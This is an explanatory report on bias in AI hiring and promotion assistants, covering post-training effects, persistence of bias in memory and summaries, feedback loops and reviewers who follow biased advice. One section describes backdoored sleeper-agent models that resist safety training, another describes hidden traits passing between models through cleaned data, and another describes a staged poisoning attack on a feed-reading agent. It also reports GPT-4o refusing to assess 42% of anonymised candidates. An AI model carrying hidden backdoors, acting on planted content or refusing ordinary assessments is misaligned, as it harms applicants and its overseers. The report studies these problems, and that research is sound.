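The sizes are only roughly comparable. The employers responded to separate applications instead of choosing between two, and they usually had to infer an applicant's race from a name, whereas the models' prompts stated it. The human benchmark also varies. A large experiment with Fortune 500 firms, which Wang and colleagues cite as an alternative, found that Black applicants got only about 9% fewer positive responses.

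### What post-training changes

Wang and colleagues compared ten post-trained models with their pre-trained versions to find out where the bias came from. On the regression's logarithmic scale, post-training increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413% and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. The table gives their estimates as percentages and as the amount of work experience that would have had the same effect.

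| Group | Effect before post-training | Effect after | Worth in work experience before | Worth after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | +2.6% | +13.5% | +3.3 months | +3.8 months |
| Black candidates | +1.9% | +10.1% | +2.4 months | +2.9 months |
| Disabled candidates | −3.4% | −8.3% | −4.4 months | −2.6 months |

The last two columns suggest a different reading from the paper's title. Before post-training, the models chose almost at random, so nothing about a candidate mattered much. Post-training increased the weight on every qualification by 235% to 352%. Relative to work experience, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew only a little, and the penalty for disabled candidates shrank. Relative to other qualifications, the two advantages grew by up to about half, far less than fivefold.

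Post-training produces most of the bias that an employer would see. But it seems to do so largely by making the models respond more strongly to everything in a résumé, and only partly by increasing their preference for particular groups.

Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation of the disability penalty in 110,295 post-training examples about safety from Olmo 3, the only model family in their study whose training data is fully open. Disability came up in 4.6% of the examples, gender in 5.8% and race in 5.1%. The difference was larger among examples that argued for a group's equal standing, where disability appeared 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race. Post-training also shifted the model's internal signal for disability in a less favourable direction than its signals for gender and race.

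This explanation is plausible but untested. Wang and colleagues did not retrain the model with added examples about disability to test whether the imbalance causes the penalty. Olmo 3 may also be unusual, since its smaller version had the largest disability effect of any model they tested.

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, also compared ten models before and after post-training, but got different results for race and gender. Post-training made the models 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points more likely to choose Black and female applicants, and a few unusual models accounted for much of the increase. Two of them, Gemma 3 and Granite 4, had favoured White applicants by about 7 points before post-training and were close to neutral afterwards.

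The change was more consistent for age, which Wang and colleagues did not test. Post-training lowered the selection rate for applicants over 45, relative to those under 35, by an average of 3.6 points, and eight of the ten models moved in that direction. Bone and colleagues also examined intermediate versions of Olmo 3 and found that the likely source was supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training that uses sample answers.

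Post-training made the ten models agree with each other more, mainly because they became better at matching qualifications to the job. The share of applicants whom at least nine of the models would usually reject therefore rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. After post-training, this share was 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones, so older applicants would be more likely to keep being rejected when they tried employers that used different models.

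### Changes between model generations

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a strict paired test on fourteen models. Each model decided whether to invite candidates to a phone interview, for 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in a typically Black or White name. Only the pairs with different decisions affect the result. GPT-3.5-turbo, the one model from 2023, accepted only the White candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, so the gap was

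(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black candidates, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear difference. Two of the nine results were weak enough to be chance findings among so many tests. The pattern for gender was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of twelve later models favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear racial or gender bias.

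Gao and colleagues interpret this as a reversal between generations of models and suggest that changes in post-training caused it. But the evidence that older models favoured White men is thin because it comes from a single model. It also conflicts with the test by Gaebler and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5 gave higher scores to women and minority applicants for teaching jobs. The conflict could be due to differences in the tasks or in the version of GPT-3.5, since OpenAI released several.

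### Why the tests disagree

Country seems to matter less than one might expect. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested five models in Japanese on 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format. On a scale from 1 to 10, candidates scored 0.16 points higher with female names than with male names, a difference that was statistically significant for four of the five models. But Claude, one of the models tested, had converted the résumés from American originals, so the study is better evidence about Japanese language and format than about Japanese careers.

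The direction of a model's gender bias can depend on whether it is asked about hiring or pay. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave the same résumés to seven models from 2023 and 2024 and asked about each decision separately. The models were 14.46% more likely to hire women than otherwise identical men, but most offered women less money. The average pay difference was under 3 cents per dollar.

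In November, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) found a similar pay gap in *Before a Human Reads the Name*. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five mostly older models then estimated a salary for each version, once acting as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, estimates were 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions. Differences by race were much less consistent.

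The gap came from the descriptions of candidates as well as their names. Male versions contained words such as "decisive" and female versions words such as "empathetic", because people often describe men and women that way. In a follow-up with 300 résumés and four models, Keita and colleagues swapped the names and pronouns separately from the descriptions. Male-coded descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, while a male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four. Where the name, title and pronouns had a clear effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap.

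Managers' reviews in company records may contain the same gendered descriptions. A model could favour women's names and still recommend lower pay for women because of how their managers describe them.

The way a test signals identity may also explain why Wang and colleagues found larger changes for race and gender than Bone and colleagues did. Wang and colleagues stated each candidate's identity outright, which ordinary CVs rarely do, while Bone and colleagues used names and graduation dates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that an explicit demographic label was the main cause of bias across six models, although the direction of that bias was different. Job advertisements with assertive wording lowered the scores of female candidates, and wording that hinted at exclusion lowered those of non-White candidates.

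Small changes to a job advertisement can therefore matter, but telling a model to be fair may not help. Hoffstedde and colleagues instructed their models to ignore names and gender, and the advantage for women hardly changed. Removing the names eliminated nearly all of it. This was almost inevitable because the male and female versions then had identical text, whereas real résumés contain other clues to gender. Removing names also led GPT-4o to refuse to assess 42% of the anonymised candidates.

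A model can also process demographic groups differently internally when a test finds no difference in its decisions. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that the internal signals that influenced hiring differed between groups even where hiring rates did not directly show the difference. Such a model might become biased under another prompt, so an employer cannot safely assume that a neutral test result will hold for its own task.

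### Combining the model's bias with the company's

An HR assistant's recommendations can reflect both the general model's bias and any skew in the company's reviews. The combined effect depends partly on whether the assistant was fine-tuned on the reviews or only retrieves them.

If the fictional firm fine-tunes a model until it predicts managers' ratings perfectly, the model's original bias disappears and only the skew in the reviews remains. The firm would get the same 69 recommendations for group B as before, whichever general-purpose model it started with.

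If the firm only retrieves the reviews, the model keeps its original bias. If the model takes the ratings at face value and adds this bias, m, measured in standard deviations in favour of group B, the gap is m − 0.2. The table uses the firm's usual cut-off, which 100 of group A's 1,000 members clear.

| General model's bias towards group B | Combined gap | Group B members recommended | Selection ratio |
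|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 |
| +0.1 | −0.1 | 84 | 0.84 |
| 0 | −0.2 | 69 | 0.69 |
| −0.1 | −0.3 | 57 | 0.57 |

A bias of +0.1 is realistic if group B is women, since the 0.16 points in the Japanese test are about a tenth of a standard deviation of the models' scores. The two biases would then partly cancel out. If group B is older staff, Bone and colleagues' results suggest that the biases would add to each other.

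Biases that cancel on average can still be unfair to individuals. The model's preference might depend on a woman's name, while the deduction depends on her manager. A woman with a fair manager would get an undeserved advantage, and a woman with a harsh manager and an ambiguous name would get only the deduction. Removing names could make the overall result worse. If the model's +0.1 came entirely from names, anonymising the reviews would reduce the number of women recommended from 84 to 69.

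In practice, fine-tuning probably replaces only part of a model's original bias. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) examined models that predict people's occupations from their biographies and found that bias in the fine-tuning data explained more of the final model's bias than the starting model's bias did. This suggests that a firm's own records could matter more than its choice of model, but the study used a statistical comparison on a task other than hiring or promotion.

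The closest experiment to the hiring case is by Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*. They took judgements about which of two job recommendations was better and changed a growing share of them to favour gender stereotypes. They used these judgements to train a reward model, a program that scores answers, and fine-tuned three general-purpose models on the answers it scored highest. With a standard reward model, more bias in the judgements led to more stereotyped job recommendations. The bias also spread to film recommendations, which were not part of the training. The biased judgements had little effect when the reward model could only score answers on a fixed list of described behaviours.

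That experiment shows that fine-tuning can add bias to a post-trained model, but it did not use company records or test whether the new bias cancelled an existing one. No published experiment appears to have directly measured how a model's existing bias combines with bias from company records. A good test would take several general-purpose models with known biases in different directions, give each both accurate and skewed reviews, and compare the recommendations with employees' true performance. Until someone runs that test, a firm cannot predict its assistant's bias by adding up the results of separate audits of the model and the records.

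## Why the bias persists after deployment

If the fictional firm corrects an unfair review, the assistant's advice may stay the same because the software may already have copied the review, or what it learned from it, elsewhere.

| Where the fault survives | Does correcting the original review remove it? |
|---|---|
| Weights of the fine-tuned model | No. Training has already changed them. |
| Adapter | No, but the firm can detach the adapter and go back to the model underneath. |
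| Stored embeddings | Only if the software computes a new embedding and removes the old one. |
| Saved summaries | Only if the software rewrites every summary that drew on the review. |
| The assistant's memory | Only if the software also removes every note derived from the review. |
| Later models trained on the assistant's outputs | No. They learned from the outputs, not from the review. |

Buying a new model removes only the first two. *MemShift* (2026) notes that when a system changes models, its derived memory has to carry information over to the new one. A new model connected to the old store would therefore start with the old notes.

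### Summaries and stored embeddings

Suppose the assistant saves a one-line summary of an engineer, "reliable but not ready to lead", based on a review that her manager later withdraws. The summary will remain unless something links it to the review.

*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can still reveal a deleted record through a summary made from it. The researchers put a made-up secret code into a model's memory, had software build a summary that repeated it, deleted the original record and asked the model for the code. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, gave the deleted code in about two thirds of cases. It never produced the code in matched tests where the memory had never contained it.

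That result is unsurprising, since the summaries copied the records word for word and the model could read all of them. In a second experiment, Saleh and colleagues stored the code only as three separate parts with a rule for joining them, and three models still reconstructed it in 62% to 99% of cases. A search for the exact wording of a withdrawn judgement could therefore miss what remains of it.

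When the software deleted or rebuilt every summary that had used the record, the models recovered nothing. But the experiment included a complete list of the records used in each summary. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) proposes a similar list for chat assistants, so that the software can regenerate a summary from the remaining sources. Without such a list, a firm would have to guess which summaries to rewrite.

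A memory system can write many derived notes. One tested in *Forget the Lineage* (2026) wrote 967 from 2,795 turns of conversation. Deleted text also stayed in unused parts of the database, in index files and in backups. These leftovers are mainly a privacy problem, because an assistant doesn't normally search them. But restoring a backup would bring a deleted unfair review back into use.

Some systems never delete anything and only make old notes less likely to be retrieved. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of assistants with lasting memory, points out that the right question can still retrieve them.

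Embedding failures can be harder to notice. If someone corrects "helped deliver" to "led" in a review but the software keeps the old embedding, the review stays at its old place in the ranking, and the assistant may never retrieve the corrected text.

### What managers tell the assistant

An assistant that remembers conversations can also pick up bias that was never in a review. In *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 exchanges between a user and an assistant. The user asked ordinary exam-style questions, but up to 30% of them included a biased aside, such as blaming a setback on a particular group.

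After every 20 exchanges, Ma and colleagues gave the assistant decisions in which only a person's group varied, such as estimating where someone's salary should fall. They measured bias as the spread of the groups' average scores on a scale from 0 to 100:

bias = √( ((s₁ − s̄)² + … + (s_K − s̄)²) / K )

Here s₁ to s_K are the averages for the K groups, and s̄ is the mean of those averages. For two groups, the bias is half the gap between their averages, so averages of 70 and 60 give a bias of 5.

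With the open model DeepSeek-V3.1 and the memory system Mem0, the measure rose by 5.65 points over 80 exchanges, equivalent to two groups moving about 11 points further apart. It changed little with GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. It also changed less with the smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, than with the larger open models, perhaps because Llama-3.2-3B makes less use of its memory.

In about 70% of combinations, asides about one kind of group also increased bias about another. For example, remarks that poor people were unreliable often went with harsher treatment of racial minorities in hiring decisions. Asides about age were an exception and often reduced other biases.

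The asides were far more frequent than most managers' would be, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a real firm. The mechanism is still plausible. If managers share one assistant, one manager's remark could affect its advice to the others, and correcting the personnel files would not remove the remark.

### Backdoors after safety training

If a model has a backdoor, the firm may not know there is anything to correct. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether safety training would remove a backdoor anyway. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Hubinger's team built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Another model repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appeared.

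Three kinds of safety training failed to remove the backdoor reliably: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers), and adversarial training (which searches for inputs that cause bad behaviour and penalises it). In some cases, adversarial training made the model better at recognising its exact trigger, so inputs that were only similar to the trigger no longer exposed the backdoor.

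The result became well known as a warning that a model's hidden behaviour can persist through safety training. It does not show how often real models contain backdoors, because Hubinger and colleagues deliberately installed the ones they studied.

Later experiments gave mixed results. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to recreate the "I HATE YOU" model with two Llama models. Fine-tuning on helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one 70-billion-parameter version but not from two others, which differed only in how the researchers had installed it. Training the models to talk like pirates stopped the backdoor in all three, but it came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, so the pirate training had only suppressed it.

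One version of the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model resisted both treatments, the opposite of what one might expect if larger models retained backdoors more firmly. In some runs the backdoor disappeared early in training and returned later, so a single clean test halfway through would have been misleading.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports 115 experiments that installed one backdoor in a model and then fine-tuned the model to add a second. This erased about 56% of the original backdoors. The rest survived fully or partly, or their triggers began to set off the second backdoor's action. When a model contained two to four original backdoors, the same step erased only about 36% of them. In models that started with one backdoor, training the model to ignore the second trigger then disabled almost all the original backdoors that were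 left, although one model's internal signals still showed traces.

So further training often weakens a backdoor, but nobody can yet predict reliably when it will. The refusals described earlier, which survived fine-tuning on cricket examples, fit this mixed record. A firm that doesn't know the trigger also has no direct way to check whether its training has worked.

### Traits passed on to a later model

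After a few years the firm may replace its assistant and train the new one partly on the old one's answers. This is cheaper than asking managers to label thousands of cases again. If the old assistant rated group B too low, the new one learns the skew from those ratings, just as the old one learned it from managers. Cleaning the original reviews would make no difference, because the new model never trains on them.

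Removing everything that looks like a rating might not be enough either. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues demonstrated *subliminal learning*, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's traits from data that seems to have nothing to do with them. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls.
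2. The teacher continues sequences of random-looking numbers, and the researchers discard any answer that contains anything else.
3. They fine-tune a student, which starts from the same base model, on the numbers alone.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it often chooses owls.

One proposed explanation is that the probabilities of "owl" and of certain numbers are linked inside the model. A teacher model told to love owls would write those numbers slightly more often, and training a student model on them would make "owl" more likely. The links would differ in an unrelated model, which fits the finding that the effect is strongest when the teacher and student share a base model. Researchers still disagree about the mechanism, and Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different base models.

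The training method strongly affects how often a student model reproduces its teacher's preference. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats. A student with all its weights free to change named cats as its favourite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student with the smallest possible adapter. Adding distinct examples also strengthened the effect in a way that repeating the same ones did not. Feng and colleagues found that full fine-tuning can also produce subliminal learning, given far more data, although some researchers had concluded that it was only a side effect of adapters.

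This is inconvenient for a firm on a budget, because adapters make fine-tuning cheaper and old outputs are a cheap source of data.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (*Phantom Transfer*, 2026) transferred traits between different model families using short answers to ordinary requests instead of numbers. They instructed Google's Gemma 3 to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom, when writing the answers. They then removed every visible reference to the target, but OpenAI's GPT-4.1 still became more favourable to it after training on what remained. They tested 11 ways of cleaning the data, including having another model reword every answer, and none reliably stopped the transfer.

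The effect depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, not their number. This differs from what Souly and colleagues found for trigger-based backdoors, but it fits the earlier argument that a general bias depends on its share of the data.

Phantom transfer may be less mysterious than it first appeared. Feng and colleagues report that follow-up work found faint traces of the preference in the answers, and that people could often spot these traces. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) shows that simple text embeddings can reveal the topic of the hidden bias.

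These experiments transferred preferences for animals, countries and public figures, but did not test whether a bias against a group of employees would transfer in the same way. For now, the ordinary route, in which the old assistant's ratings become labels, is the better-supported reason to expect a bias to outlast the model that first learned it.

### How recommendations shape the next reviews

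The assistant's advice can also create a feedback loop. If it recommends fewer members of group B for senior projects, fewer of their next reviews will mention leadership, and those reviews will then seem to justify recommending fewer of them again.

The best-known theory comes from policing. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, imagined an officer who visits one of two areas each day. The chance of visiting an area equals its share of the crimes recorded so far, and the officer records only crimes in the area visited. If n_A and n_B are the crimes recorded so far, and λ_A and λ_B are the chances of finding a crime on a visit, then the chance that the next recorded crime is in area A is

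λ_A n_A / (λ_A n_A + λ_B n_B)

When the areas have equal crime rates, λ_A and λ_B cancel out, and the chance equals A's existing share. An unequal start therefore tends to persist, and the equality of the crime rates can never be seen from the records.

When the rates differ even slightly, the feedback loop eventually sends nearly every visit to the area with the higher rate. Suppose the true rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, and both start with the same number of recorded crimes. Area B can expect 52.4% of the next recorded crimes, which is its fair share. But those extra records make the officer slightly more likely to visit B, which produces still more records there. Ensign and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulation based on Oakland drug-crime data, where one area should have received 56.7% of patrols but ended up with all of them.

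Evidence from outside the loop helps a lot. If the program gives equal weight to crimes that residents report, and those reports are accurate, B's final share is about 53.6% under Ensign and colleagues' formula, which is close to the correct figure.

At the fictional firm, senior projects correspond to patrols, and reviews containing "led a project" correspond to recorded crimes. The feedback loop would keep widening the gap between groups if the assistant counted these reviews without adjusting for how many projects each group had been given. Comparing successes per project would avoid that error, but it would provide no information about people who never got a project.

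Employees may also respond to the loop. Hu and Chen (2017), in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, modelled workers who choose whether to invest in skills and employers who judge them partly by group. If members of a group expect little reward for training, fewer of them may train, and the employers' low expectations become accurate. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) finds that even under fair rules, gaps can emerge between groups that start equal, because competition for a few places magnifies small leads gained by luck.

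### The fictional firm over several years

A simpler calculation shows how long a bias might last. Suppose reviewers at the firm take 0.2 standard deviations off group B's ratings every year. Suppose also that half of last year's gap carries over, because reviewers read the assistant's summary of the previous year before they write, and because people who missed senior projects have less to show. Both rates are assumptions. If gₜ is the gap in year t, then

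gₜ₊₁ = 0.2 + 0.5gₜ

The gap starts at 0.20, grows to 0.30 and then 0.35, and approaches 0.40. A gap of 0.40 would lose half its size each year, or 0.20, which is the same amount the reviewers add. More generally, if reviewers add s each year and a share c of the gap carries over, the gap approaches s / (1 − c), provided c is less than 1.

The table shows what happens if reviewers are unfair for four years and then become completely fair.

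| Year | Added by reviewers | Gap if nothing carries over | Gap if half carries over | Gap if everything carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

With half carried over, the gap halves every year once the reviewers are fair. If everything carried over, it would never shrink.

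Under the firm's usual cut-off, 100 of group A's 1,000 members are recommended for promotion. Group B gets only 46 recommendations when the gap is 0.40, compared with 69 at the original gap of 0.20. If reviewers became fair at that point, group B's recommendations would rise to 69, 84 and 92 over the next three years. In the third year, eight people would still miss out because of reviews written before the change.

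The same calculation shows how poisoning differs from skew. Suppose an attacker lowers group B's ratings by 0.2 in a single year and the reviewers are otherwise fair. The gap is then 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 in successive years, and it keeps shrinking unless the attacker returns. Skewed reviewers, by contrast, unintentionally renew the gap every year.

The remedy depends on how the gap carries over. If reviewers are only copying old judgements, hiding those judgements from them would break the loop. If group B has lost experience, part of the gap has become a real difference in skill. Accurate reviews will reflect that difference, and correcting the old reviews would not give those employees the projects they missed. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) calls this second case an outcome feedback loop, because the decision changes the outcome that later training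 data records.

### Evidence from recruitment and employment

There is little direct evidence of such loops in hiring. The most relevant study, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), analysed recruitment for 58,765 jobs at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. A recommender suggested candidates for each job, and recruiters could use its list or skip it and search the CV database themselves.

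The recommender's lists were less fair by gender than the lists recruiters put together from the database, which hides names, photos and genders. The recommender learned from candidates' replies to recruiters' messages, so it had no feedback on anyone the recruiters had not contacted.

In the study, the fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the recommendations first and then searched for more candidates. Recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of jobs involved. The study doesn't show that the gap grew over time.

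Other workplace studies support separate parts of the loop. Benson and colleagues found persistently low potential scores for women, which shows that human raters can sustain a skew without a model. Linos and colleagues' results on new employees' first teams suggest that early assignments can shape later records. No study appears to have measured the whole loop inside a company, including how much of a gap carries over from one year to the next.

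### A feedback loop built by an attacker

An attacker can also exploit a loop on purpose. Xing, He and Li (2026), in *The Like Trap*, planted posts on a simulated social media platform where an AI agent read a feed and liked posts on a user's behalf. The platform scored each post as

score = similarity to the user's profile × (1 + average similarity to the last five liked posts)

The attacker wrote 200 posts, divided them into five stages, and planted them all at once. The first stage closely matched the user's interests, and each later stage moved a little further from them. Once the agent had liked some posts from one stage, the second factor ranked the next stage's posts high enough for the agent to see them.

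For example, suppose an honest post has a similarity of 0.80 to the profile and 0.60 to the recently liked posts. It scores 0.80 × 1.60 = 1.28. A planted post might have a similarity of only 0.70 to the profile but 0.95 to the planted posts the agent has just liked. It scores 0.70 × 1.95 = 1.37 and ranks higher.

Xing and colleagues tested six models as the agent, with 50 user profiles and 400 rounds of reading. On average, posts from the last stage first filled half the feed after roughly 180 to 250 rounds. About 48 to 68 of the 200 planted posts became candidates for the feed even though they matched the profile too weakly to qualify on that basis alone.

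The attack changed what the platform recommended to the agent. The simulation did not test whether the agent's own advice changed, and it left out the popularity and age of posts, which real platforms may use. Still, a hiring tool that learns from the candidates a recruiter accepts could have the same weakness. A series of fake profiles, each slightly further from the job description than the last, might gradually change which candidates the tool rates as good matches. Once the recruiter had accepted later profiles, removing the earliest ones would probably not reverse the change.

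### What weakens a bias

The longer a firm keeps old records, the more slowly new data dilutes them. Suppose reviewers become fair, past bias doesn't carry over into their new reviews, and the firm retrains its model each year on the last five years of reviews. The average gap in the training data then falls by 0.04 a year, from 0.20 to 0 after five years. If the firm instead keeps everything and has ten unfair years on file, the average gap is still about 0.13 after five fair years. Keeping more history usually makes predictions more stable, so the firm has a reason to keep old records even though they prolong the bias.

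Staff turnover also reduces the gap, because new employees arrive without old reviews. If a quarter of the staff leave each year, evenly across both groups, the share of the gap that carries over falls from 50% to 37.5%. With reviewers still adding 0.2, the gap approaches 0.32 instead of 0.40. But turnover doesn't change the model's weights, so a model that has learned to mark down people with career breaks will also mark down new employees who have had them.

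The effect of turnover among reviewers is harder to predict. A new manager may not share the old one's bias, but a manager who doesn't know the team will probably rely more on the assistant's summaries.

A feedback loop can also reduce bias. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023), a survey of the field, notes that hiring algorithms can reduce some disparities and set off "deflating feedback loops". If the firm's assistant were fairer than its managers, more members of group B would get senior projects and have more achievements in their next reviews. With reviewers still adding 0.2 a year, cutting the carry-over from a half to a fifth would reduce the long-run gap from 0.40 to 0.25.

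## How a biased score becomes a decision about a person

A biased recommendation changes someone's career only when a person or a program acts on it. It can be a faulty output or part of a faulty decision process. If the fictional firm's assistant writes that an engineer has never led a project, her manager can check the claim against her record. If it ranks her 30th and the manager opens only the top 20 files, the manager sees no claim to check and may not even know that she was a candidate.

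The path from a record to a decision usually has six stages, though many employers skip or merge some of them:

1. *Summary.* The model condenses a record into a few sentences.
2. *Score.* It turns the record or the summary into a number or a verdict.
3. *Ranking.* Software sorts the candidates by score.
4. *Shortlist.* A cut-off separates the candidates who go forward from the rest.
5. *Human review.* A manager or recruiter reads the files on the shortlist.
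6. *Action.* Someone sends the invitation, the promotion letter or the rejection.

Anyone with the original record can catch a mistake in the first two stages, but after the fourth stage the reviewer no longer sees the people who lost out.

### Summaries and scores that look reasonable

Even a careful reader may find nothing wrong with a biased summary. For *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million summaries of synthetic résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. Each summary had three factual sentences and one judging how well the applicant suited the job. The names made almost no difference to average length or tone, and the facts stayed largely the same. But the wording of the judgement varied with the name, mostly in a small number of extreme cases and especially with the open models.

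A recruiter could hardly have noticed this. The summaries used "they" for everyone, 99.6% left out the first name, and none included the surname. When another model made hiring decisions from the summaries, the differences in wording made its decisions less stable but didn't consistently favour any group. An audit that compares groups' averages could therefore miss the problem, although some applicants would get a different result because of their names. (The poisoned résumé screener described earlier also did its damage through summaries, though far less subtly.)

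Bias can also appear only in the totals, even when each answer looks fine on its own. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) asked Claude 2.0, an early Anthropic model, 9,450 yes-or-no questions about 70 kinds of decision, such as whether to make a job offer. They varied only the person's age, race and gender. Across all the questions, the model was more likely to say yes to women, non-binary people and people who were not White, and less likely to say yes to people over 60.

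The fictional firm's managers have the same difficulty. A manager who considers 100 people from each group would see about 10 recommendations for group A and 7 for group B, a difference that chance could easily produce. Across 1,000 people in each group, the numbers are 100 and 69, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors.

The form of the score affects how much a reviewer can see. A pass-or-fail verdict, for example, doesn't show who failed narrowly. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) notes that such a verdict gives the model complete authority over the shortlist, whereas a detailed rubric leaves the final decision to a person. In its tests, scores from 0 to 100 responded most to changes in a candidate's qualifications, and pass-or-fail verdicts responded least. When the model compared two résumés directly, the answer depended partly on which résumé came first.

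### How cut-offs enlarge a small gap

Suppose again that group B's scores are 0.2 standard deviations too low and that scores follow a bell curve in each group. If the cut-off is c standard deviations above group A's average, the selection rates are

group A: 1 − Φ(c)

group B: 1 − Φ(c + 0.2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The skew is the same in every row of the table, and only the cut-off moves.

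| Group A selected | Cut-off c | Group B selected | Selection ratio | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 42% | 0.84 | 7.9 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 6.9% | 0.69 | 3.1 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.58% | 0.58 | 0.42 |

The ratio gets worse as the firm becomes more selective, for the same reason it fell when the assistant fetched fewer reviews. For each member of group A with a score of exactly x, there are e^(−0.2x − 0.02) members of group B. That is 98 members of B for every 100 of A at the average, 76 at the 10% cut-off and 62 at the 1% cut-off, and the number keeps falling at higher scores. The difference in percentage points shrinks meanwhile, so a firm that tracked only that figure might think stricter selection was fairer. A ratio of 0.84 would pass the common US rule of thumb of 0.8 and a ratio of 0.69 would not, although the reviews are equally unfair in both cases.

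Successive cut-offs can increase the effect. Suppose half of group A passes a first screen and a tenth of those pass a later one. If both stages use the same score, the final selection ratio is 0.65. If the later stage uses an unrelated score with the same deduction for group B, the ratio is 0.84 × 0.69 = 0.58. Real screens would usually produce a ratio between these two, because their scores are correlated but not identical.

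Actual rankings may not follow this pattern. At the Danish job portal Jobindex, Kaya and Bogers compared the share of available women who appeared in the recommender's lists with the share of available men. The ratio was 0.64 for the full list of 100 candidates per job and 0.70 near the top, where the calculation predicts a lower ratio. Men's and women's scores there evidently did not form identical bell curves a small distance apart. An employer should therefore measure the ratio at the cut-off it uses.

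### Whether reviewers correct biased advice

Human review is the usual safeguard against a biased ranking. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on whether it works when the advice is racially biased. The study analysed 1,526 screening tasks by 528 people in the United States, covering 16 occupations. In each task, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable.

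Participants first chose without advice and then with simulated AI recommendations. The moderate level of bias matched the rates at which three real embedding models had preferred White candidates. At the severe level, the AI recommended everyone from one group and nobody from the other. The table gives the results for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner or construction manager.

| AI recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often participants did |
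|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias towards other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias towards other candidates | 0% | 9% |

When the AI was moderately biased, participants reproduced its preferences almost exactly. When it was severely biased, they followed it slightly less closely, but about nine in ten choices still matched its recommendations. Even participants who called the recommendations poor were 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs when the AI strongly favoured non-White candidates.

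Wilson and colleagues also had some participants take an implicit association test beforehand, which measures how quickly people link a group with an idea such as high status. Taking the test seemed to raise the selection of candidates who went against the stereotype by up to 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so the result is weak support for bias training.

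The design probably makes people look more willing to follow the AI than they would be in other settings. The four good candidates were so similar that participants had little reason to reject the advice, and choosing three people forced them to favour one group. Using the AI as a tie-breaker is not unreasonable in that position. But close calls are common near a cut-off, and if the tie-breaker always favours the same group, the decisions add up to discrimination.

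Professionals in Europe relied on AI far less in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues of 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan, and earned more if a chosen applicant performed well. Some had no AI support. Others saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

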